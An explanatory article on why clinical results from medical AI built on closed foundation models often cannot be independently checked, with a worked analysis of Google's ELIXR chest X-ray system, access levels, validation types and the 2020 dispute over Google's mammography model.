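# Closed medical AI models and independent testing: why published clinical results often cannot be reproduced, and what has been proposed

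## What has to be available before someone else can check a clinical AI result?

Medical AI systems read X-rays, answer doctors' questions and estimate a patient's risk of illness or death. Developers now build many of them on foundation models, which are large models that a company trains on broad data, such as text and images from the web, for people to adapt to many tasks. Some foundation models are closed, meaning that only the owner can run them and everyone else sees at most the output. Google's PaLM 2, the base of a chest X-ray system, is a closed model. When a journal publishes a clinical result from a system built on a closed model, other researchers often cannot repeat it, try the system on their own patients or look for its errors. How much they can check depends on what the owner shares, which can range from nothing beyond the article to everything needed to rebuild the system.

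### From base model to medical system

Training a foundation model means adjusting its weights, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has a file containing the weights, the necessary code and enough computing power can run the model.

A team building a medical system usually starts with an existing foundation model, called the base model, and adapts it. The easiest way is to put a written instruction in front of every query. Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the training on medical examples, which changes the model's weights. With images, developers often leave the base model unchanged and use it only to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A much smaller model then learns from the embeddings to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Finally, the team sets a threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag.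 The doctor sees only the flag, but a change to any of these parts can affect whether it appears.

Outsiders can use a model without its weights by sending queries to the owner's servers through an API, an interface for other software. The owner decides which version of the model replies. Some owners offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists three for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. A query that names only "GPT-4o" goes to the default version, which can change.

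Three degrees of openness matter for checking a result. The owner of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps its weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data and training code may be secret; the examples in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) include Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, comes with weights, training data and training code. The label "open source" does not guarantee that the training data is available, because the Open Source Initiative's definition accepts a detailed description of the data instead. A model's brand name is also an unreliable guide to its openness. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) classed the February 2024 version of Mistral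 Large as proprietary and the July 2024 version as open-weight.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial tools at a university hospital in Ankara. Among other things, the tools flag fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) on chest X-rays. The researchers used a CT scan taken within two days of the X-ray to determine whether fluid was there, and they excluded fluid that showed on the CT but could not be seen on the X-ray. They counted findings rather than patients, so a patient with fluid on both sides appears twice in their counts.

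| | Fluid present (482) | No fluid (1,322) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A flags it | 407 | 195 |
| Tool A does not | 75 | 1,127 |
| Tool B flags it | 296 | 85 |
| Tool B does not | 186 | 1,237 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a tool detects. Tool A detects 407 of 482 effusions, or 84%, and tool B detects 61%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a tool does not flag, which is 85% for A and 94% for B. Both tools have an overall accuracy of 85%, even though A misses 75 effusions and B misses 186.

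A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how often flags are right. In Ankara, 68% of tool A's flags were correct. That figure depends on how common the disease is, and in the Ankara group more than a quarter of the assessed findings were real effusions. In the emergency department that López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues (2024) studied in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, the prevalence was 9.1%. If tool A had the same sensitivity and specificity there, only about 36% of its flags would be correct.

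Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool at one threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) but also raises more false alarms. The AUC covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two films with fluid score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1, the film with fluid scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Published AUCs for pleural effusion include the 0.79 that López Alcolea and colleagues measured and the 0.95 in the trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*. These figures are for different products and different patients, so the gap does not show which product is better.

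Nobody can calculate an AUC without the score for every film. At least one of the two Ankara tools did not supply scores, so the radiologists could neither compare AUCs nor try other thresholds. A model with a good AUC can also give badly wrong risk estimates. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 across a decade of British and Irish operations, but by the end it predicted an average death rate of 7.6% when the real one was 2.8%.

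### Four kinds of check

Suppose a hospital team publishes a fluid detector and reports an AUC of 0.95 on 1,000 of its own films. The narrowest check is reproduction, in which a second group applies the same model and scoring procedure to the same films to see whether it also gets 0.95. This catches a scoring bug or a mislabelled file, but not a flaw in the data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient details and factors such as scanner model and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Correctly rerunning the original test would have given 0.78 again without revealing this problem.

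Replication tests the claim itself, with a new implementation, new data or both. For example, the second group trains its own detector from the published description and tests it on newly collected films. Articles often lack the detail for this. According to *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), researchers who tried to replicate studies of mortality prediction found the written descriptions insufficient for collecting comparable patient data. A closed base model adds to the difficulty because the second group has to substitute another model. If the new detector reaches only 0.85, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong or the substitute was weaker.

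In an external validation, someone runs the finished detector on films from another hospital or a later year. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the model is tested as it stands, without being refitted to the new patients. Models usually do worse in these tests. Across 104 cardiovascular models in Van Calster and colleagues' review, the median AUC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on outside patients. About a third of that drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Models that predict acute kidney injury often lose between 0.05 and 0.1 in AUC, according to *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, and more than two thirds of the studies in that review had no external validation.

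Whether an evaluation is independent depends on who does the checking, and it can take any of these forms. For the fluid detector, people with no stake in it would choose the films, decide the correct answers, run the test and publish whatever they find. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators need the means to run and repeat the tests and to continue the work over time. By that standard, a hospital that depends on a vendor's goodwill for access is only partly independent, even if it publishes freely.

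External validation is independent only when someone other than the model's developers runs it, a distinction people often miss. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* covers 380 newly developed models. Of these, 103 had been externally validated, in every case by the investigators who built the model.

"Reproducibility" has several meanings, which can mislead anyone reading across fields. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, point out that some authors swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". The US Food and Drug Administration uses a third meaning. Its draft guidance, as quoted in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, defines reproducibility as agreement between repeated measurements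 under different, pre-specified conditions, which a device can achieve in the manufacturer's own laboratory.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have to an AI system. These are black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (also seeing some internal signals), white-box access (seeing everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (seeing training data, code and documentation). *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) divides access into seven levels. The table below adapts these scales to checking a clinical result. A gradient, in the fourth row, measures how much the output would change if a given input or weight changed slightly.

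| What the outsider has | Is the reported number right? | Does it hold in my hospital? | For whom does it fail? | Why? | Was the test in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | No, beyond checking the arithmetic | No | Only the groups the authors reported | No | No |
| Finished product | Only with the original test cases and the same version | Yes, for the installed version | Yes, with enough local patients | No | No |
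| API | Only with the original test cases, instructions and snapshot | Yes, if patient data may go to the owner's servers | Yes | Hints only | Indirect signs |
| Embeddings or gradients | As for an API, plus any small model the authors put on top | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Partly: which features of the image move the score | Indirect signs |
| Weights | Yes, with the original test cases and settings | Yes, offline | Yes | Largely, but not back to the training data | Indirect signs |
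| Weights, code and training data | Yes, with the original test cases | Yes | Yes | Best chance | Yes, by searching |

A hospital that wants to know whether a tool works on its own patients needs only the finished product. The Ankara group had nothing more and still found an important failure. Tool B's sensitivity for fluid was 72% on standard films but 45% on portable films, which staff take at the bedside of patients too ill to move. Tool A's sensitivity barely changed. The researchers could not explain the difference. No other group can repeat their test, because they could not disclose the vendors' names or the software versions, and the films are private.

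How well a researcher can explain a model's answers depends on what has been released. An API may hide instructions, filters and several models, and Michaelov and colleagues argue that an outsider then cannot attribute a good or bad answer to any one part. With the weights, a researcher can run the model by itself, examine its internal signals and fine-tune it to see what changes. Tracing a failure back to the examples that caused it requires the training data.

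Researchers need access to the training data to determine with confidence whether data contamination inflated a model's score, meaning that test questions or answers were in that data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Tarabanis and colleagues took their cardiology questions from a paywalled question bank and searched Google for the first ten words of each one to confirm that the questions were not freely available online. This makes contamination less likely, but it cannot rule out that a developer obtained the question bank some other way.

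### Why medicine is a harder case

Users tend to notice when ordinary software breaks, but a doctor who relies on a fluid detector may not know the right answer in advance, and the detector gives the same result for a missed effusion as for a clear film. Someone finds these mistakes only by rechecking the cases with a better test, as the Ankara group did with CT.

A clinical model's performance also depends on where and when it is used, so even an honest result from the developer's own site doesn't establish how well the model will work elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues point out that patients, equipment and ways of measuring differ between hospitals and change over the years. They conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, and they recommend a local test before any hospital starts using one.

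In the European Union, a medical AI product needs clinical evidence before it can go on sale, but that evidence is not public, so journal articles are often the only evidence buyers can see. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for such articles on 173 certified radiology products and found none for 34% of them. Of the 421 articles they added to an earlier survey, 45% were independent of the vendor.

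Private patient data makes a result harder to check even when the model is open. A group that downloads the weights of the fluid detector still cannot reproduce the 0.95 without the original 1,000 films, and the hospital usually cannot release them. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare and report that 74% relied on private data or did not share code. Their keyword search missed some public datasets. In a hand check of 30 papers, half used public data, but the search had found only a third. Both methods found that 23% of those 30 papers shared code. The usual workarounds are to share artificial patient records or real ones with the names removed. Artificial records tend to leave out rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments, and someone may be able to re-identify patients in the real ones.

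Privacy rules mostly prevent medical AI from reaching the highest level of openness, because a developer can publish everything about a base model and still be unable to publish the patient records used to fine-tune it. The rules also affect who can run an external validation. A hospital can run an open-weight model offline, on its own images. If the model is available only through an API, the hospital has to send the images to the owner's servers, and if it is not allowed to, it cannot run the test.

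## What can an outsider check in a chest X-ray system built on PaLM 2?

In August 2023 researchers at Google described ELIXR, a system that classifies chest X-rays, finds X-rays that match a typed description, answers questions about an X-ray and checks radiology reports for mistakes. *ELIXR* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has a long supplement with training settings, instructions and results for each disease, so a reader can follow each part of the system. PaLM 2 is one of those parts, and only some of the published results depend on it.

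### How Google built ELIXR

The first stage, ELIXR-C, trains an image encoder, a network that turns an X-ray into an embedding, together with a text encoder that does the same for the radiologist's report. Training moves each X-ray's embedding closer to that of its own report and further from those of other reports. Afterwards, the embedding of an X-ray showing fluid around the right lung should be close to that of the words "right pleural effusion". The image encoder started with weights from an earlier Google network trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays.

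The second stage, ELIXR-B, adds an adapter called the Q-Former, a small network between the image encoder and the language model that condenses the image into 32 vectors. The Q-Former is trained in two phases, the first without a large language model. In phase 1, it learns from X-rays and reports by bringing the representations of matching pairs closer together, judging whether a given X-ray and report belong together, and predicting the words of the report.

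In phase 2, Google's team connected the Q-Former to PaLM 2-S, one version of PaLM 2. PaLM 2-S receives the 32 vectors as if they were words and generates the report's "impression", the short conclusion that radiologists write. Training reduces the mismatch between that text and the real impression by adjusting the Q-Former and a small network that connects it to PaLM 2-S. The team kept the weights of the image encoder and PaLM 2-S fixed.

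Only some of the training data was public. For stage one, the team used MIMIC-CXR, a public set of 243,324 X-rays from a Massachusetts hospital, and two private sets, with 485,082 X-rays from five hospitals in India and 165,182 from one in Illinois. The private sets hold nearly three quarters of these images. Stage two used MIMIC-CXR alone. Most of the test data was public: CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, and VQA-RAD, a set of questions and answers about radiology images. In 2023, nobody outside Google could have rebuilt even stage one as described without the private data, whether or not they had access to PaLM 2.

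### Which results ran through PaLM 2

| Task | Main result | Closed language models involved |
|---|---|---|
| Classification without labelled examples | Mean AUC 0.850 over 13 findings | None |
| Classification with a small classifier, trained on 1% or 10% of CheXpert | Mean AUC 0.893 or 0.898 over 5 findings | None |
| Image search | Score of 0.76 out of 1 over 19 searches | None |
| Question answering | 58.7% correct on VQA-RAD | PaLM 2-S |
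| Report checking | 62.5% correct on 48 reports | PaLM 2-S and Med-PaLM 2 |

To classify an X-ray without labelled examples, the system compares the X-ray's embedding with those of two kinds of phrase, such as "left pleural effusion" and "normal study". The closer the X-ray is to the first kind, the higher its score for fluid around the lung. Image search ranks a collection of X-rays by how close they are to the typed words. Both tasks need only ELIXR-C or the phase 1 version of ELIXR-B. The team chose one saved version of the Q-Former for these tasks and another as the starting point for phase 2.

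For question answering, ELIXR-B first writes an impression of the X-ray. PaLM 2-S then receives the 32 vectors, the written impression and the question. On yes-or-no questions, the system was correct 87.8% of the time when the right answer was "no" but only 42.6% of the time when it was "yes", so it missed more than half of the findings that were present. To learn how much PaLM 2-S relied on the vectors and how much on the written impression, an outsider would need to remove one of them and ask the questions again, which only someone who can run PaLM 2-S can do.

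The system uses a second closed model to check radiologists' reports. PaLM 2-S first answers twelve questions about the X-ray, such as whether there is a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and on which side. Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical version of PaLM 2, then compares those answers with the radiologist's report and lists the disagreements, working only from text.

### Why a text API is not enough to rebuild the rest

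Suppose an outsider has the image encoder, MIMIC-CXR and an API for PaLM 2-S that takes text and returns text. Phase 2 is still out of reach. To improve the Q-Former, the outsider has to know how the error L changes when its weights θ change. The Q-Former affects the error only through the vectors z that it sends to PaLM 2-S, so the calculation splits into two factors:

dL/dθ = dL/dz × dz/dθ

The outsider can compute the second factor, because it involves only the Q-Former and the connecting network. The first is the gradient of the error with respect to the input of PaLM 2-S. Computing it requires working backwards through every layer of that model, even though the model's weights stay fixed. A text API doesn't return gradients, so the outsider can't compute this factor. It doesn't accept vectors either, so even an outsider who had the trained Q-Former could not use it to ask PaLM 2-S about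 an X-ray.

Google's team used its own interface to PaLM 2-S to train the Q-Former. It ran 32 copies of the model on servers that received the Q-Former's vectors and sent back gradients, so the training program did not need to hold the model's weights. In principle, an owner could offer outsiders the same kind of access without giving the weights away. Google has since retired PaLM 2.

Xu and colleagues point out that a developer can attach the adapter to a language model other than PaLM 2, including a publicly available one, and they describe retraining it as straightforward and relatively inexpensive. That seems right, since phase 2 used only public data and the Q-Former is orders of magnitude smaller than the frozen image encoder. But the result would be a replication, and a score below 58.7% might mean only that the new language model performed worse. Xu and colleagues also found that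 question answering and report checking depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, and that the best wording depended on the language model. Anyone attempting a fair replication would therefore have to rewrite the instructions as well.

### What a reader can recover from the printed numbers

An outsider with nothing but the article can still check its arithmetic, and in this case that turns up a good deal.

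The reported image search result matches the published scores. A radiologist gave each of the top five X-rays for a search 2 points for a match, 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise. The score divides each X-ray's points by log₂(position + 1), so that lower places count for less, then adds up the results and divides the sum by 5.90, the total for five perfect matches. For the search "pneumothorax", ELIXR-B scored 0.214. That corresponds to one correct X-ray in second place, since 2/log₂(3) = 1.26 and 1.26/5.90 = 0.214. The supplement lists all 19 scores, which average 0.76 and include twelve perfect ones, as the abstract reports. Some searches still failed completely, and neither version of ELIXR found any fractures.

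The published classification averages do not match the supplement. The supplement lists ELIXR-C's AUC for each of the 13 findings, and their mean is 0.824, not the published 0.850. Leaving out fractures and a category called "pleural other" raises it to 0.849. For ELIXR-B, the mean is 0.784 over all 13 findings and exactly the published 0.846 over the remaining 11. One of the article's figures also covers 11 findings, because it leaves out those with five or fewer positive cases. The published averages almost certainly cover 11 findings but are labeled as covering 13. Leaving out the two rare findings is reasonable, since the interval around ELIXR-C's fracture AUC runs from 0.444 to 0.876, but readers who see "13 findings" will not know they were left out.

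The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a later family of Google's open-weight medical models, lists the same 13 AUCs with their correct mean of 0.824. Google's *CXR Foundation model card*, which documents the released image encoder, still lists "0.846 across 13 findings".

The "13 findings" label affects the comparison with CheXzero, an earlier system from another group. Xu and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.838 for CheXzero under that label and conclude that ELIXR beat it. If CheXzero's average covers 13 findings, ELIXR-C's comparable figure is 0.824 and CheXzero was ahead. If it covers 11, ELIXR-C keeps a small lead. On the five findings that the article treats as CheXpert's main ones, CheXzero is well ahead in the same table, at 0.889 against 0.851. The 0.851 also doesn't match the supplement, where the five AUCs average 0.866.

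### Worked example: 62.5% or 60.4%?

The abstract gives an accuracy of 62.5% for report checking, but both tables of detailed results give 60.4%. The test used 48 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, eight for each of six categories: pneumothorax, pleural effusion, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), consolidation or pneumonia, lung lesions, and no finding. The team put a mistake into some reports and left the others unaltered. They scored each case 1 if the system spotted the mistake or correctly passed an unaltered report, and 0 otherwise.

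According to the article, four of the categories each had two unaltered reports, two with left and right swapped, two with the main finding removed and two with a false finding added. Edema usually affects both lungs, so the team swapped no sides in that category and used three unaltered reports, three additions and two removals. The "no finding" category had four unaltered reports and four additions. The last column below is the sum of these counts.

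| Change to the report | Cases in the table | Accuracy in the table | Correct answers | Cases by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 53.3% | 8 | 15 |
| Left and right swapped | 8 | 87.5% | 7 | 8 |
| False finding added | 15 | 60.0% | 9 | 15 |
| Main finding removed | 9 | 50.0% | 5, if there were 10 cases | 10 |
| Total | 48 | 60.4% | 29 | 48 |

The removal row must be a misprint. It lists nine cases, which brings the column to 47 instead of the stated 48, and its 50% accuracy is impossible with nine cases. With ten cases, five correct answers bring the total to 29 of 48, or 60.4%. The second table, which sorts the same cases by disease, also gives 29 correct answers (8, 2, 5, 5, 6 and 3). The abstract's 62.5% would be 30 of 48, one more than the tables support.

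One report hardly matters next to the uncertainty of such a small test. Neither table has an interval, but a reader can compute one with Wilson's formula, where p is the share of correct answers, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 29 of 48 this gives a range of about 46% to 73%, and for 30 of 48 about 48% to 75%. A program that approved every report would get the 15 unaltered ones right, or 31%, so ELIXR was doing something useful, but it is hard to tell how useful from 48 cases.

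Combining the two tables shows that the system wrongly objected to seven of the 11 unaltered reports that described a real abnormality, a result Xu and colleagues do not discuss. The system got all eight "no finding" cases right, and four of those were unaltered reports. It got eight unaltered reports right in total, so only four of the 11 describing an abnormality were among them. Xu and colleagues do write that a hospital would need fewer false alarms, especially because real reports contain far fewer mistakes than this test set. The seven false alarms suggest the system was far from meeting that need, though 11 cases is very few.

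An outsider cannot tell from the article which report accounts for the difference between 29 and 30. The radiologist may have changed a grade after the team wrote the abstract, or someone may have miscounted. An outsider also cannot tell whether another radiologist would have graded the answers the same way, because one radiologist, a co-author of the article, graded them all. Publishing the 48 sets of answers and grades would settle the first question and let a second radiologist address the other, without requiring Google to release any model. The question-answering results have a similar gap. They cover 574 of the 584 questions in the VQA-RAD test set, perhaps because some answers were ungradable, which the scoring rules allow for.

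### Comparing open rivals with a closed system

Xu and colleagues compared ELIXR with two models whose code and weights anyone could download. In image search, MedCLIP scored 0.49 and ELIXR-B scored 0.76. In question answering, MedVInT got 27.9% right and ELIXR got 58.7%. ELIXR could not be downloaded when the article came out, so the developers of MedCLIP and MedVInT could not run the comparison themselves.

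The conditions of a comparison can determine which model scores higher. The official split of VQA-RAD uses some of the same images in its development and test questions, which inflates the scores of models trained on it. Xu and colleagues made a new split without the overlap, did not train ELIXR on any of the questions, and ran a version of MedVInT that had not trained on them either. This careful comparison was possible only because MedVInT was open. MedVInT reaches 81.6% after training on VQA-RAD, but that figure is not comparable with their results because it comes from the official split and covers all kinds of radiology images.

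The team chose which saved version of ELIXR-B to test using 209 VQA-RAD questions about images outside the test, which may have favoured ELIXR slightly. The team also chose the searches, and small changes in wording had large effects. ELIXR-B scored 0.214 for "pneumothorax" and 0.83 for "left pneumothorax". An outsider could run MedCLIP on other searches, or train MedVInT on the new split and test it again. Outsiders could not run or retrain ELIXR, so they had only the results Google reported for it.

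### What Google released later

Google had offered outsiders part of its X-ray work before ELIXR. Its *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (2022) announced CXR Foundation, a tool that used the earlier network to turn a developer's X-rays into embeddings. Users sent their images to Google's servers, and Google accepted only images without patient details and only for research.

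Google announced open models for chest X-rays, skin images and pathology on November 25, 2024 (Healthcare Brew, 2024). The chest X-ray release contains the original network, ELIXR-C and ELIXR-B (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, *Health AI Developer Foundations*, 2024). Anyone who accepts Google's terms can download the weights, run them on a local computer, fine-tune them and use them in commercial products.

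The release includes the image half of ELIXR but not the language half, which contains the phase 2 adapter and PaLM 2-S. According to the model card, the software produces embeddings and makes no diagnosis by itself. Both of its output formats have 32 vectors, which matches the Q-Former after phase 1. An outsider can now repeat the classification and search tests, since CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are public and the supplement includes the phrases and searches. Repeating them would also settle ELIXR's average over 13 findings.

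A repeat test may not exactly reproduce the study, because it is unclear whether the released weights are the ones that Xu and colleagues tested. The version on the model card is dated August 2024, a year after the article, but the card gives the article's performance figures. Descriptions of the training data also differ. Xu and colleagues trained ELIXR-B on MIMIC-CXR alone, Kiraly and colleagues mention more than a million X-rays from five Indian and four American hospitals, and the model card lists 821,544 X-rays. These may be different ways of counting the data for different parts of the system. If an outsider got 0.80 instead of 0.824, one possible explanation would be that the model had changed.

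Downloading the weights also doesn't guarantee that the model will run. In a forum post, *Missing `serving_default` Signature in Google CXR Foundation ELIXR-C-v2 TensorFlow Model*, a user reported that one of the files would not run when they followed the official examples. Other researchers have got the model working. Google now lists CXR Foundation among its "legacy" models and has closed all the research servers, but the weights are still available.

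### Outside tests of the image encoder

At least two groups have tested the released encoder. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared it with Microsoft's MedImageInsight. For each of four findings, the Imperial College London researchers took 1,000 X-rays with the finding and 1,000 without it from each dataset, then trained the same kind of small classifier on each model's embeddings.

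| Finding | Dataset | CXR Foundation (AUC) | MedImageInsight (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | MIMIC-CXR | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.822 | 0.863 |
| Edema | MIMIC-CXR | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 0.941 | 0.958 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Opacity | MIMIC-CXR | 0.775 | 0.782 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.955 | 0.922 |

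The ChestX-ray14 rows are the fairer test of Google's encoder because it was trained on MIMIC-CXR. They show that its embeddings contain useful information about X-rays from a hospital outside its training data. They don't confirm the 0.850, because Shin and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled examples and looked at only four findings.

The other group used images that neither Google nor the public had. Li, Merkow and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, sorted 8,842 X-rays into seven categories, including rib fractures, pneumothorax and several kinds of tubes and lines. With the best of five classifier types, CXR Foundation reached a mean AUC of 0.890, third among six models behind MedImageInsight (0.938) and Rad-DINO (0.911). Eight of the 14 authors work at Microsoft, which makes MedImageInsight, so the study is independent of Google but not of the top-ranked model's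 maker. Li and colleagues also report that CXR Foundation's embeddings are 1,024 numbers long, which matches neither format on Google's model card, so it is hard to know exactly which output they tested.

The most worrying outside result concerns the earlier network that gave ELIXR's image encoder its starting weights. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on that network's embeddings for 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 patients. Compared with the average over all patient groups, the classifiers performed 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients at detecting pleural effusion, and 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women at recognising X-rays with no finding. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the network may be unsafe for clinical use.

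Glocker and colleagues also trained a conventional network directly on CheXpert, and it performed better overall, with smaller differences between groups. Training could adjust all of its weights to Stanford's images, while Google's network stayed fixed. That could explain the gap in overall performance, but it is a less convincing explanation of the differences between groups, because they measured those against each model's own average.

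Glocker's team found this without the weights, because embeddings and patient records are enough to compare groups. Finding out why the differences arise is harder. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), Glocker argued that such models "need to be fully accessible and transparent". Google partly did this a year later, releasing the weights but not the private X-rays from India and Illinois. Neither of the later studies repeated the comparison for the new encoder. Shin and colleagues did not break down their results by patient group, and Li and colleagues did so only for MedImageInsight. CheXpert is public and the weights are free to download, so another group could run the comparison now.

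## Why do developers publish medical results without releasing the model?

Google eventually released ELIXR's image encoder, but not the language models that answered questions about the X-rays. Developers of other prominent medical systems have also published results without releasing the model that produced them. The table covers three such systems from Google and one from Microsoft.

| System | Base model | Headline result | What the developer shared | Who can query it now |
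|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM | PaLM | 92.6% of its answers agreed with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of clinicians' answers | A new set of test questions | No public access |
| Med-PaLM 2 | PaLM 2 | 86.5% correct on MedQA, a set of questions like those in the US medical licensing exam | Its instructions and most of the test questions | No public access; selected customers could query a version called MedLM until Google shut it down |
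| Med-PaLM M | PaLM-E, which combines PaLM with an image model | Clinicians preferred its chest X-ray reports to radiologists' reports in up to 40.5% of cases | Its test collection, built from 12 public datasets | No public access |
| MAI-DxO | Models from several companies; best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 83% correct on 304 very hard cases, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials | Evaluation code and a cost-estimating method, both promised | Under study at a Boston hospital |

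The Daily Beast's *Medical AI Chatbots Need Standards—but Not From Google* reported that a panel judged 5.8% of Med-PaLM's answers potentially harmful, against 6.5% of clinicians' answers. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) compared Med-PaLM M's reports on 246 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The best version's report was preferred in 40.5% of cases, so the radiologist's report won or tied in most cases.

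*Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to Med-PaLM 2, the names of the public question sets, and the six steps by which the model checks a draft answer against Google search results. Another team can put the public questions to a different model or build the same search procedure around it, but without access to Med-PaLM 2 it cannot check whether that model gives the answers in the article. The result closest to hospital work comes from 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist doctors 65% of the time. The article's data statement does not list these questions, and the supplement gives only examples.

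Google's team had the same problem when it compared Med-PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4. Because GPT-4 is proprietary, Singhal and colleagues could not check whether its training data contained the test questions. For their own model, they searched PaLM 2's training data for each question, counting a match if the whole question or at least 512 characters of it appeared there. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, 21% matched. Med-PaLM 2 answered 75.0% of the matching questions correctly and 70.5% of the others. On MedQA only 0.9% matched, but the share rose to 11% when the team shortened the required match to 120 characters. Singhal and colleagues recommend this kind of search over tests that only query a model, which they consider inconclusive. Outsiders cannot repeat the search to verify Google's results.

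MAI-DxO is a program that runs on top of other companies' models and makes them act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft published the results in the journal *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), Microsoft plans to give researchers the evaluation code, which should let them score their own systems in the same way. To rerun MAI-DxO, they would also need Microsoft's program and the same version of the underlying model. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the gain in accuracy came from better base models, which Microsoft's program then amplified. The doctors in the comparison were generalists, although hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or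 teams, so the system's 83% against the doctors' 36% overstates its lead over normal care.

### The 2020 dispute over Google's breast-screening model

Google's researchers had already defended keeping a medical model private. In 2020, Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in *Nature* that an AI system could read mammograms and, in some settings, outperform radiologists. That October, the journal published an objection, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020), with a reply from seven Google employees.

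McKinney's team said it could not release the training code because the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". The team considered its written description detailed enough for others to build the system with public software. Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected to the missing code and found that the description lacked details a second group would need. The system combines three neural networks, and each needs training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the weights. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear, so a second group would have had to guess them. The article also left out how the team had randomly altered the training images, a common technique that can change performance considerably.

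Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed several ways around the obstacles. Google could have published the code even if it would not run elsewhere, or packaged it with the software it needs. It could have shared the trained model and protected patients with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. If the mammograms had to stay private, Google could have released the model's prediction and the correct answer for each case. At a minimum, a few independent investigators could have received access to the data to verify the analysis. Without any of this, Haibe-Kains and colleagues wrote, the article amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

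The objection was that the article did not provide enough for other teams to try to reproduce its findings. In *Clarion call*, a trade-press report on the dispute, Pearson wrote that no other team had been able to reproduce them, which makes it sound as if others had tried and failed.

In their reply, McKinney and colleagues thanked their critics for noticing the missing settings and supplied them in an addendum, along with more detail on the altered images. They also said that any researcher can apply for access to the largest dataset in the study, a British collection called OPTIMAM, which Google had helped to fund. Another group had already published results using it. The American mammograms belonged to a hospital system that had agreed to share them with Google alone, so Google could not pass them on.

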